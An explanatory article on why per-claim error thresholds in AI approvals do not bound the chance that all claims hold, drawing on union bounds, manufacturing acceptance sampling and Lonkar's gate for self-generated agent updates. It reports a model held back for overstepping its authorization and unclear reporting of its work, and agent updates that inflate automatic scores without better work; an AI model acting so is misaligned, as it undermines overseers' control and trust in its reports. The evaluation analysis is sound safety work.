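# Approving AI systems claim by claim: individual error thresholds and the failure rate of the whole

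## Accepted claims and the chance that all of them are true

Organisations that release AI systems usually approve them against a list of claims, such as "this failure occurs in at most 1 use in 1,000". Each claim has its own test or threshold. Once a claim passes, it becomes an accepted claim, and the people who run the deployment rely on it as true. Approving claims this way does not show how likely it is that all the accepted claims are true, or how often the deployed system will fail.

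A system must pass every item on such a list to be approved. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) describes high-stakes deployments in which one failed critical check is enough to stop a release. Groups have different minimum standards. For example, a compliance group may insist on a hard constraint, while a safety team may insist on a baseline of robustness. The approval process typically collects only a yes or a no from each group.

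OpenAI made a decision of this sort in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out tasks without human help that had been due for release in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. It fell short on staying within its scope and authorization, and on telling users clearly what work it had done. The improvement did not make up for these shortfalls, and the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* gives the company's verdict that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

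Proposals for testing AI agents, systems that plan and act through software tools, use the same rule. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) combines an overall readiness score with "hard block" conditions, such as a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence. Any one of these prevents release regardless of the score, because a good average could otherwise hide an unacceptable defect. The lists can also get long. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a suite of pass/fail tests that grew from 122 to 563, all of which run on every change to a system.

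A failed gate is easy to act on. It is much less obvious what a developer knows when all 563 tests pass.

### Three meanings of an error threshold

Suppose a developer wants to establish the claim above, that a certain failure occurs in at most 1 use in 1,000. The developer runs 3,000 independent trial uses and accepts the claim if the failure never appears. "Error threshold" could refer to at least three different numbers here.

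One is the failure rate stated in the claim, 1 in 1,000. The system either meets that rate or doesn't, however much anyone has tested it.

The error rate of the test is the probability that a system passes although the claim is false of it. A system that fails very slightly more often than 1 time in 1,000 will get through 3,000 trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). Worse systems pass less often, so this error rate is at most about 5%. The test can also reject a true claim, which wastes a good system but adds no false claim to the list.

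The doubt about a claim is the probability that it is false now that the developer has accepted it. Doubt depends on both the test and how plausible the claim was beforehand. Suppose every system reaching this test either never shows the failure or shows it slightly more often than 1 time in 1,000. If half the systems are of the second kind, a pass leaves a doubt of just under 5%. If nine in ten are, a pass leaves a doubt of about 31%. A test error of 5% therefore does not guarantee a doubt of 5%, though people easily confuse the two.

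A per-item threshold is the largest value an approver allows for one claim on its own, and it can apply to any of these quantities. Some testing tools separate them. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, configures a deployment gate with one setting for the pass rate the agent must reach and other settings, α and β, for the statistical errors of the test.

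The same separation appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Its objective is that the system has a probability below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer separately explains how confident it is in each supporting claim and in the objective. If the developer is 90% confident that the system meets the objective, and thinks the rate is more like 1 in 1,000 if it doesn't, the overall yearly probability is about 1 in 10,000. That is a thousand times the objective, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the system doesn't meet the objective.

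### Limits on the probability of the conjunction

Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the doubts about n accepted claims, where the doubt about a claim is the probability that it is false. The claim that all of them are true is their conjunction, which is false if at least one of them is false. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. The sum can overshoot the true probability because it counts twice any situation in which exactly two claims are false, three times any in which exactly three are, and so on. It can't fall below the true probability because it counts at least once every situation in which any claim is false.

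There is a limit on the other side as well. A conjunction cannot be more probable than its least certain member. Together these give

max(0, 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)) ≤ P(all n claims are true) ≤ 1 − max(e₁, e₂, … eₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), which calls doubt "uncertainty", presents the lower limit as a theorem about arguments. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises the maximum to 4/11. An approval has this form whenever "the system is safe enough" follows from the accepted claims taken together. A companion theorem shows that if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches the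 maximum. So an approver who knows only the individual doubts cannot claim a better guarantee than the lower limit.

That guarantee disappears after fairly few claims. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine point out that if each premise has a probability e of being false, the conclusion is no longer guaranteed any probability above zero once there are 1/e premises, unless it would still follow without some of them. With a 5% chance of error per claim, this happens at 20 claims, and with a 1% chance, at 100.

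If the claims are independent, so that learning the truth or falsity of some would not change the probability of the others, there is an exact answer. The probability that all are true is the product

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Adams and Levine deliberately do not assume independence in their bounds. They regard it as an inductive assumption, which must be supported with evidence about the world and does not follow from the doubts themselves. It is a strong assumption for claims about a single AI system. Two claims may rest on the same test environment, or on the same belief that the model behaves in use as it did under test, and if that belief is wrong, both claims can be false at once. A single fault or circumstance that can make both claims false is called a common cause.

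The expected number of false claims is the sum of the doubts, e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, whether or not the claims are independent. If each claim scores 1 when false and 0 when true, the total score is the number of false claims. The expected score of claim i is eᵢ, and expected values add even when the scores are dependent.

### Twenty claims with 5% doubt each

If a system has 20 accepted claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the probability that all 20 are true can be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how the claims are related. The lower limit is 0 because the 20 chances of error add up to 100%. If the claims are independent, the probability is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

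| How the claims depend on each other | All 20 true | Exactly one false | Two or more false | Expected number false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim is always false, each equally likely to be the one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Independent | 36% | 38% | 26% | 1 |
| All true or all false together | 95% | 0% | 5% | 1 |

In the top row, the approver has 95% support for each claim but also knows that one of them is false. This is the situation behind the lottery and preface paradoxes. In the bottom row, all the claims are false if one common cause occurs, which has a probability of 5%, and all are true otherwise.

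A 5% threshold on each doubt keeps the expected number of false claims here to at most one, but it does little to determine whether they occur singly or all at once. The table is therefore not a ranking from worst to best. In the bottom row, 1 deployment in 20 begins with every safety claim false. In the top row, no deployment has more than one false claim, so a deployment that can withstand any one false claim is always sound.

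Smaller doubts narrow the range. With 20 claims and a doubt of 0.1% about each, the chance that all are true is between 98% and 99.9%, and independence gives almost exactly the lower figure, so an approver could reasonably stop worrying about dependence. Adding more claims widens the range again. If each of the 563 tests in *Falsifiable Release Gates* stood for a claim with a doubt of 0.1%, the limits would be 44% and 99.9%, with 57% under independence. If the doubt about each of the 563 claims were equal, it could be no more than about 1 in 5,600 to guarantee a 90% chance that all were true without any assumption about dependence.

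### How often the whole system fails

The union bound has a second use, which is easy to confuse with the one above because the arithmetic is identical. This use adds failure rates and takes the truth of the claims as certain. Suppose each of the 20 claims concerns a different way of failing and asserts a rate of at most 1 use in 1,000. Even if all 20 claims are true, the aggregate failure rate, meaning how often the system fails in at least one of these ways, can be as high as 20 in 1,000, or 1 use in 50, which is 20 times the rate any single claim allows.

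With a probability of at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts, the aggregate failure rate is no higher than the sum of the asserted rates. This holds only if the list of claims covers every way of failing that counts, and it is the most that individual thresholds can guarantee without knowledge of dependence. For the 20 claims with 5% doubt each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed probability is zero and there is no assurance that the aggregate failure rate is even as low as 1 in 50.

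The doubt about a claim doesn't indicate how far off the claim would be if it were false. A claim of "at most 1 in 1,000" is false whether the true rate is 1.1 in 1,000, which may hardly matter, or 1 in 10.

### When safety does not need every claim

The limits above apply to the conjunction of all the accepted claims, but some useful conclusions don't require every claim to be true. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say that they are Democrats. Each report is believable enough on its own, but it would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 of the people are Democrats. Concluding that at least 600 are seems reasonable, because that doesn't depend on any particular report.

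The conclusion that at least 600 of the 629 reports are true fails only if 30 or more are false. Suppose each report has a 3% chance of being false, so that the expected number of false reports is about 19. However the errors depend on one another, the probability of 30 or more is at most 19 divided by 30, or roughly 63%, because anything higher would push the expected number above 19. This bound guarantees only about a 37% chance that the conclusion is true. If the errors are independent, the probability of 30 or more is about 1%, so the conclusion is very likely to be true.

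Backup safeguards work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, meant to ensure that if one fails, others may prevent or limit the harm. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same structure, although it concerns abstract premises. Suppose claim p has a doubt of 1/11, and q and r have doubts of 2/11 each. The doubt about safety can reach 5/11 if safety requires all three claims, but only 3/11 if it requires p and at least one of q and r.

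But 3/11 is also the ceiling with p and q alone, because in the worst case q and r are false in exactly the same circumstances and the second safeguard adds nothing. If q and r are independent, the probability that both are false is 4/121, and the ceiling falls to about 12%. When claims tend to be true or false together, the whole list is more likely to be true, but a backup is less likely to work when the first safeguard has failed.

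OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to its next stage, and at each stage it also judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A list of passes doesn't readily settle that second judgement. An approver has to work out what the passes together justify saying about the whole system, how far dependence among the claims changes it, and what to do about the claims that are probably false when nobody knows which ones they are. Manufacturers, aircraft certifiers and medical-device regulators have all had to deal with some version of these questions, and have settled them differently.

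## Acceptance sampling in manufacturing

Manufacturers often have to decide whether to accept goods that they cannot test in full. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. The military could not test every bullet, because it would have had none left to ship, but without any testing some might have failed in battle. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods, or "lot", and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the results.

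### How a sampling plan works

A single sampling plan consists of a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, c. The inspector tests n units and accepts the lot if at most c are defective. A unit is defective if it fails its specification in at least one respect. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* notes that such a unit may still be satisfactory in use, because specifications commonly include a margin of safety.

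Take a plan with n = 125 and c = 3. If a factory turns out defective units at a rate p, independently of one another, the probability that a lot passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(125, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(125 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3

where C(125, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from 125. This gives the following results.

| Defect rate in production | Lots that pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
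| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 4% | 26% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 6% | 5% |

A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the probability of accepting a lot against the lot's defect rate. A buyer would like the curve to drop vertically at the agreed limit, so that the plan accepts every lot within the limit and rejects all others. Only inspecting every unit achieves that. A larger sample makes the curve steeper but costs more to inspect.

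The producer's risk is the probability that a lot of a stated good quality fails, which is 3.7% for this plan at a defect rate of 1%. The consumer's risk is the probability that a lot of a stated bad quality passes. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives 5% and 10% as the customary values for the two risks. The limiting quality, called the "lot tolerance percent defective" in older texts, is the defect rate at which the probability of passing falls to the chosen consumer's risk. With a consumer's risk of 10%, the limiting quality of this plan is about 5.3%. A buyer who hears that a lot "passed at 1%" may not realise that a lot with a 5% defect rate would have had a 12% chance of passing.

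Both risks are error rates of the test, so the probability that an accepted lot is bad also depends on the share of bad lots the supplier sends. Suppose every lot is either good (1% defective) or bad (4% defective). If one lot in ten is bad, about 2.9% of accepted lots are bad. If half are bad, that figure rises to about 21%, with the same plan and the same consumer's risk.

Before these curves were in common use, many firms inspected a fixed percentage of each lot. *Statistical Quality Control* shows that this works badly for a 10% sample with no defects allowed. Lots that are 4% defective pass 81% of the time when they contain 50 units, but less than 2% when they contain 1,000. A producer of such goods would have a strong motive to submit them in small lots. Unless the sample is a large part of the lot, the protection depends almost entirely on how many units the inspector tests rather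 than on the lot's size.

### The standards and their switching rules

By 1927, according to *Introduction Historical Background*, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig had drawn up tables of sampling plans for the Bell telephone companies. They published the tables in 1941 and completed a set for the US Army the following year. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes the standards that followed. Military Standard 105A, issued in 1950, combined Army and Navy tables with the work of a research group at Columbia University. The 1963 version, 105D, became the American standard Z1.4 in 1971 and, with minor changes, the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974. The last military version, 105E, appeared in 1989. The Army stopped supporting it in 1995, but the civilian standards, now ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and ISO 2859-1, still use its basic tables.

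A buyer who uses these tables first chooses an AQL. The letters originally stood for "acceptable quality level", but ASTM (2018), a standards body that has kept the 105E plans in use, now reads them as "acceptance quality limit". *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the Department of Defense's text of 105E, defines the AQL as the limit of a satisfactory process average when a supplier submits a continuous series of lots. The department also states that the AQL alone does not determine the chance that an individual lot will pass, and that it gives a contractor no right to supply any defective unit.

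Levinson (2018) explains that the Z1.4 plans give a lot at the AQL roughly a 95% chance of acceptance. The plan with n = 125 and c = 3 does this for an AQL of 1%. A plan that lenient at the AQL cannot be strict just above it, and this one still accepts 76% of lots at twice the AQL. The buyer's protection comes mainly from what happens after lots start to fail, which is why the AQL is defined for a series of lots.

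For an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 1.5% and lots of 1,201 to 3,200 units, the normal plan is to sample 125 units and accept the lot if no more than 5 are defective. When two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the inspector switches to tightened inspection, which allows only 3 defective units. After five consecutive lots pass, the inspector returns to the normal plan. After ten consecutive passes, if the samples have had few enough defects and production is steady, the inspector may switch to a reduced plan with a sample of only 50. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting lots under the standard until the supplier has corrected the problem.

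The rules make a large difference to a supplier whose goods are 4% defective. Under the normal plan alone, 62% of its lots would pass. The formula in *Attribute Sampling Plans* for combined normal and tightened inspection gives a long-run pass rate of 26%. This equals the pass rate under the tightened plan, because a supplier that passes only 26% of the time would hardly ever get the five consecutive passes needed to leave that plan. In practice, the supplier would soon reach five failures and have to stop.

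Switching rules don't help an inspector who has a single lot and no history. For isolated lots, the Department of Defense tells users to choose a plan by its limiting quality. The abstract of the American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003) likewise describes Z1.4 as a system to be used with switching rules on a continuing stream of lots. A single plan used without those rules is still lenient towards the supplier, but it lacks most of what was meant to balance that leniency.

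### Average quality after inspection

A manufacturer can also do something with the lots that fail. If inspectors go through every unit in a failed lot and replace the defective ones, the average quality of everything that leaves the inspection station improves. For lots of size N, the average outgoing quality is

AOQ = P(pass) × p × (N − n) / N

because the only remaining defects are in the untested parts of lots that passed.

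With n = 125 and c = 3, the average outgoing defect rate cannot exceed about 1.55%, the average outgoing quality limit, however bad the incoming goods are. The outgoing rate peaks when the incoming rate is a little under 2.4%. Better lots contain fewer defects to begin with, and worse lots fail so often that inspectors remove the defects from most of them. If the incoming rate is 4%, inspectors fully check about three lots in four, and the outgoing average is only 1.0%.

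But three quarters of the lots behind that average contain no defects, and the remaining quarter are still about 4% defective. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of Process Oriented AOQL and LTPD Sampling Plans* (2023), which keeps the Dodge and Romig tables in use, therefore distinguishes two kinds of protection. A limit on average outgoing quality suits parts that are mixed in a common storeroom before use, while a limiting quality suits lots that stay separate, such as a shipment to one customer. The same distinction applies to any approval that guarantees a good average, since a customer who receives a bad lot, such as a hospital, does not benefit from the clean lots sent elsewhere.

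The guarantee also requires that inspectors can find and replace every defective item in a failed lot. It does not apply when testing destroys the product, and it weakens if full inspection misses some defects.

### Ten characteristics with a plan each

So far each unit has been either good or defective. Most products have many characteristics, and a buyer may set a separate sampling plan for each. Suppose a product has ten, such as a length, a resistance and the strength of a weld. Each is out of specification in 1% of units, independently of the others, and each plan uses n = 125 and c = 3.

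A lot then passes all ten plans with a probability of 0.963^10, or about 68%, even though 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of its units have at least one defect. This happens even when each test works as its designers intended. The 9.6% is close to the upper limit of 10% that the union bound gives for ten failure rates of 1%.

Rejecting the other third of the lots helps little. In large lots, 9.2% of outgoing units still have a defect if inspectors screen each rejected lot only for the characteristic that failed, and 6.5% do if they screen it for all ten.

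Suppose the inspector instead applies a single plan to the whole unit and counts it as defective when any of the ten characteristics is wrong. With the same 125 units and the same acceptance number, only about 1 lot in 600 passes. This requires no extra testing if the inspector already checks each sampled unit for all ten, and the buyer only has to set the limit on the total number of defective units.

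The military standard lets a buyer set an AQL for a group of defects taken together, either alone or in addition to AQLs for the individual defects in the group. The groups are usually based on seriousness. A critical defect is likely to make the product hazardous or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from performing its function. A major defect is likely to cause failure or materially reduce usability, and a minor defect is unlikely to do either.

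The standard also classifies each defective unit as critical, major or minor according to its most serious defect. A unit with a critical and a minor defect is a "critical defective", and a "minor defective" has only minor defects. Since no unit falls into two classes, the percentages for the three classes add up to the percentage of units with any defect. A buyer who tolerates 0.1% critical, 1% major and 4% minor defectives therefore tolerates 5.1% defective units in total.

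An inspector can instead count defects per hundred units, so that a unit with three defects counts three times. The ten characteristics above produce ten defects per hundred units whether or not they are independent, but the 9.6% of defective units would be lower if the same units tended to fail in several ways. Counting defects therefore requires no assumption about dependence, but it gives less information about how many customers will receive a bad product.

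Grouping defects under one limit solves the problem within that group. Under the standard, a buyer "may" set group limits but doesn't have to, and the switching rules apply to each class independently. No rule covers the total across classes, so a supplier can be at the limit in every class at once. This is reasonable for scratches and faulty brakes, which there is no reason to add together. But when several defects all lead to injury, the buyer has to put them under a single limit to control their combined rate.

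### Plans that allow no failures

Some buyers find it odd to accept a lot after finding three bad units in it. Under a zero-failure plan (c = 0), one defective unit is enough to reject the lot. *Statistical Quality Control* notes that people who choose such plans without statistical analysis often do so under the "illusion" that a perfect sample means a perfect lot.

If the true defect rate is p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, a tester needs this probability to be no more than 5% when p is 1%. That requires 299 failure-free trials, since 0.99^299 is 4.95% and 0.99^298 is just over 5%.

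The rule of three is a convenient approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n trials without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 3/n. The limit is about 1% for 300 trials and about 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 trials, which is why the opening example of a safety claim used 3,000. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, all n trials would succeed less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

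Zero-failure plans can save much inspection. A sample of 43 with no defects allowed gives a lot that is 5.3% defective about a 10% chance of passing, the same protection as the plan that samples 125 items and allows three defects. But the smaller sample rejects more lots from good suppliers. Lots that are 1% defective fail it 35% of the time, against 4% for the larger one. Levinson therefore recommends zero-failure plans when the supplier is extremely confident of its quality. Chirico (2018) reports that the aerospace standard AS9138 uses an acceptance number of zero, which is meant to shift the emphasis from the producer's risk to the consumer's. Zero-failure plans are strict only if the sample is large enough. A sample of five would pass 82% of lots that are 4% defective.

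To pass the 299-trial test 19 times out of 20, a supplier also needs a system far better than the claim requires, with a true failure rate of about 1 in 5,800. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000, a tenth of the claimed limit, would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

Zero-failure testing shows the advantage of a combined limit clearly. Suppose a tester runs 299 trials, checks each one for ten kinds of failure, and finds none. Treated as ten separate tests, the results support ten claims that a particular kind of failure has a rate of at most 1%, each with a test error of 5%. Added together, these claims only limit the aggregate failure rate to 10%, with a combined test error of up to 50%. Treated as one test for any of the ten failures, the same trials support a claim that the aggregate failure rate is at most 1%, with a test error of 5%. The ten separate claims are weaker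 only because they leave out the fact that no trial failed in any way. A combined test helps only when the tester can check for all the failures in the same trials. Claims about fire resistance and battery life, for example, usually need separate experiments.

Counting failures becomes impractical when they are very rare. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The Department of Defense restricted its sampling plans to AQLs of 0.01% or higher and described them as unsuitable where defect rates could be in the parts-per-million range.

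### When sampling sorts nothing

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood published a theorem that the number of defective units in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. This seems to undermine lot-by-lot sampling. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995), a thesis on a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, describes the theorem and how the quality expert W. Edwards Deming used it.

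The theorem applies when the lots come from a stable process, in which every unit has the same probability of being defective, regardless of the others. If each unit has an independent 4% chance of a defect, for example, the results for the sample do not change the odds for the rest of the lot.

*Statistical Quality Control* gives an example in which 4% of the units a process makes are defective. The units are divided into lots of 50, and inspectors test five from each lot, accepting the lot only if all five are good. They reject 18.5% of the lots, and 3.6% of the units in the accepted lots are defective. This small improvement comes entirely from the five units the inspectors checked. The other 45 are still 4% defective on average, which makes 1.8 defective units in a lot of 50, or 3.6%. Once inspectors remove the defective units they found, the rest of the rejected lots are not appreciably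 worse than the accepted ones.

Deming concluded that a buyer in this position should inspect either everything or nothing. If inspecting a unit costs k₁ and letting a defective unit into production costs k₂, inspection saves an average of p × k₂ per unit, where p is the defect rate. The buyer should therefore inspect every unit if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and none if it is smaller. If inspection costs $1 and a failure costs $50, the threshold is a defect rate of 2%. Inspecting a sample would only reject some lots at random.

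The usual reply is that processes do not stay stable. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, explains that the limits in the classical plans are meant to protect against outliers. When a tool breaks or a supplier changes a material, some lots become much worse than the others, and sampling can detect them. In the earlier example, where one lot in ten was 4% defective and the others 1%, the plan with n = 125 and c = 3 reduced the share of bad lots from 10% to 2.9%. Mood's theorem does not apply there because the lots differ by more than chance.

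Puntel also objects on practical grounds that companies rarely know k₁, k₂ and p accurately, that transport can damage goods from a well-run process, and that reliable suppliers occasionally have problems. He also thinks the indirect effect of sampling is likely to matter more than the direct one, since a supplier whose lots keep failing will either improve or lose the customer.

Puntel's remaining argument is less convincing. Critics of acceptance sampling generally prefer control charts, on which a manufacturer plots measurements during production and looks for signs of change. He replies that control charts also rely on samples, so Mood's theorem counts equally against them. But the theorem concerns what a sample reveals about the rest of a lot when p is fixed, whereas a control chart is used to detect changes in p, which samples can reveal. The statistician Donald Wheeler defended the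 charts in a 2014 reply to a Quality Digest reader, saying that finding out how good a batch is afterwards is never as good as knowing what happened while it was being made.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much lots vary in quality. Sampling is valuable for spotting unusual lots and estimating how well the process is working. It can't separate good lots from bad when they all have the same underlying quality, and a buyer can't tell from a long record of passes whether that is the case.

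### Sampling the output of AI agents

Some proposals apply these methods to AI agents. One of them, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, responds to the volume of work that agents produce, and cites a study in which 61% of the code changes that agents submitted to popular open-source projects received no recorded review. The post suggests treating a batch of output from one workflow as a lot, such as a week's updates to a program's software components or a day's 500 summaries of customer enquiries. A team would choose an AQL for each kind of work, perhaps 4% for cosmetic problems in documentation and 0.1% for incorrect refunds. If a sample contained too many defects, people would review the rest of the lot and audit the workflow's recent output.

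Much of this applies to AI agents. The Department of Defense said its plans could cover services, data, records and administrative procedures, so the method isn't limited to metal parts. The department also asked for lots of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. An agent that handles one kind of request during one day can meet that requirement fairly well, and the post rightly warns against mixing workflows. An explicit limit would also be better than reviewing whatever looks important, because a team could then calculate what it was likely to miss.

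For the suggested refund limit, an AQL of 0.1%, the smallest sample in the military tables is 125. If no errors are allowed in the sample, a lot in which 1% of refunds are wrong, ten times the limit, still passes 28% of the time. Inspecting a series of lots is more reliable, because an error rate that stays at 1% has less than a 1% chance of passing four samples in a row. By then, however, the agent may have paid out four lots of refunds. A factory can hold goods in a warehouse until they are inspected, and an agent's work needs a similar delay if inspection is to prevent harm and not just detect it.

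Mood's theorem also limits the usefulness of lot-by-lot sampling for agents. An unchanged model that handles an unchanging mix of requests may be a very stable process. If it makes mistakes independently at a rate of 4%, a team that accepts Monday's output and rejects Tuesday's is responding to chance. The team would do better to pool the samples, estimate the error rate, and decide whether people should review all of this work or none of it, much as Deming recommended. Sampling by lots is more useful for noticing a change, for example after a model update.

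Inspectors must also be able to recognise a defective output. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) treats AI agents as outside suppliers of simulation models of physical equipment. On four synthetic tasks, two agent configurations passed the usual acceptance test in every repetition, but passing did not certify that a client could adapt the model later. Two models of a magnet behaved alike, yet an engineer could have adapted one and would have had to refit the other. A larger sample or a lower acceptance number would not reveal this difference, because the test does not measure it. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in 157 open-source agent projects, where current checks gave only partial protection against high-risk actions. They call for testing whole workflows instead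 of checking individual features.

The comparison with manufacturing is weaker when copies of a model share a fault, because a result from one lot may not hold for other work. A random sample is still valid for the finished lot it came from. If 1% of 3,000 outputs are wrong, a random draw of 125 will contain errors about as often as the tables show, whether those errors have thirty causes or one. But if an agent mishandles every request of a certain kind, and this kind makes up 1% of its requests, a zero-failure sample of 125 has about a 28% chance of missing the fault. If a new customer then raises the share of such requests to 20%, the agent's failure rate rises to 20%, even though the model has not changed and every previous lot may have passed.

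The same problem affects trials before release. If a developer runs one prompt 299 times without a failure, the result is evidence about that prompt only. To make a claim about general use, the developer needs 299 requests drawn at random from those that users will actually make, but nobody can sample from those requests before deployment. A factory inspector can sample at random because the whole lot is already in the warehouse. Shared faults also matter when one AI-written program is used to catch another's errors, since both may fail on the same input.

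Under the military standard's switching rules, inspectors must return from reduced to normal inspection if production becomes irregular or if other conditions warrant it. By analogy, a new model version, a new tool or a new group of users ought to end any reduction in checks an agent has earned, because ten clean weeks before the change are like ten lots from a different process.

Ordinary manufacturing inspection does not address users who look for failures, because looking for defective bolts does not make them more common. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action in response to 1 in 10,000 of the requests it might receive. A test of 299 random requests would find no failures 97% of the time, and the conclusion that the failure rate is below 1% would be correct, since the actual rate is far lower. Someone who tried 10,000 random requests would have a 63% chance of triggering the action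 at least once, and a person with some knowledge of the system could do so much sooner. They could then repeat the request or publish it, and the failure rate among people who used it would be close to 100%.

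## Testing many requirements and many versions of an AI agent

An AI agent can change its behavior without changing its underlying model by rewriting its own prompts, stored memories or rules for using tools. Each rewrite makes a new version, and the developer has to decide whether to keep it. A version usually has to meet several requirements at once, and an agent may propose hundreds of versions. Adding requirements makes a bad version less likely to pass, but the developer becomes more likely to approve at least one bad version as the agent proposes more of them.

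*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule for making this decision. The paper contains proofs and simulations but no trial with a real agent.

### An acceptance rule for self-generated updates

Under Lonkar's rule, a new version must beat the current one on at least one primary objective, such as the share of tasks it completes, by a margin the developer fixed beforehand. It may not fall short of an older reference version by more than a stated tolerance on any protected capability. It must also pass every governance check, such as limits on its tools and data or a requirement for human approval, regardless of its scores.

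The reference version stays fixed because small losses add up. If each version only had to come within 2 percentage points of its predecessor, ten updates could produce a total loss of 20 points. A developer who wants to replace the reference must test the new one against the old one, and each replacement's tolerance counts towards the total permitted loss.

Nobody can observe true performance directly, so the rule uses lower confidence bounds. For each requirement, a tester runs both versions on the same n fresh tasks, scores them from 0 to 1, and averages the differences. The tester then subtracts an allowance for chance of √(2 ln(1/e)/n), where e is the allowed test error. With 5,000 tasks and a test error of 1%, the allowance is about 4 percentage points. The version passes only if the result exceeds the margin.

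The tester makes a second allowance in case the automatic scorer overstates the new version's improvement. Both the automatic scorer and a more trusted procedure, such as blinded human judges, score a separate calibration sample. The tester compares the scores to estimate the overstatement, and subtracts an upper limit on it too. Every version needs its own calibration sample, because an update may change the agent's style in ways that raise its automatic scores without improving its work.

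A new version can be accepted, rejected or judged inconclusive. It is inconclusive when its lower bound misses a threshold but the data do not show that it is worse. The current version stays in place after either a rejection or an inconclusive result, but Lonkar wants the records to distinguish the two because an inconclusive version may be a good one that was tested too little. An accepted version runs with limited traffic or permissions before it replaces the current one.

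The rule limits the family-wise error rate, which Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes as the probability of any false positive in a set of tests. Here, a false positive is a version that passes although it does not meet one of the performance requirements. Lonkar proves that, over an unlimited series of versions, the probability of even one false positive is at most a level the developer chooses, such as 5%. The proof does not cover the governance checks or abilities that nobody measured.

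The guarantee also assumes that testers fix the requirements and margins in advance, freeze each version before drawing fresh, independent samples, and take both samples from the same kinds of task. The trusted scoring procedure defines good performance, so if the human judges are systematically wrong, the guarantee holds only relative to their judgements. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which describes a similar gate, adds that an update can change the conditions under which the agent is judged. The paper uses published statistical methods but does not prove that their combination is safe.

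Lonkar's simulations show how much the acceptance rule depends on the calibration sample. Each condition had 3,000 series of ten versions. About half the versions improved the agent by 25 percentage points, the others made it 10 points worse, and the required improvement was 5 points. When the automatic scorer overstated improvement by 25 points, a harmful version appeared to be 15 points better. Without calibration, the rule accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. Only about 1 series in 1,024 would contain no harmful version, so the rule failed in practically every series that contained one.

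With calibration, the rule accepted no harmful versions in any of the nine conditions, but it accepted only 53% to 76% of the good versions when each sample had 5,000 tasks. It accepted all of the good versions when each sample had 20,000 tasks.

Lonkar then deliberately broke an assumption by having the scorer exaggerate by only 5 points on the calibration tasks, while it still exaggerated by 25 points on the others. Harmful versions now appeared 10 points better even after the correction, and the rule accepted at least one of them in each of the 3,000 series. The large samples, with 100,000 tasks each, made the wrong result more certain.

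### Approval that requires every test to pass

Many approval processes have the all-or-nothing form that Choo and colleagues describe, where one failed check blocks deployment. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, showed that a long list of such tests, each with a 5% error, does not have a much larger error overall.

Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Suppose a fabric is too flammable, and the buyer approves only fabrics that pass every test. This fabric will pass the flammability test at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass the other eight cannot raise its chance of approval. The same argument applies to each standard, so a fabric that violates at least one is approved at most 5% of the time, however many standards there are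 and however the test results depend on one another.

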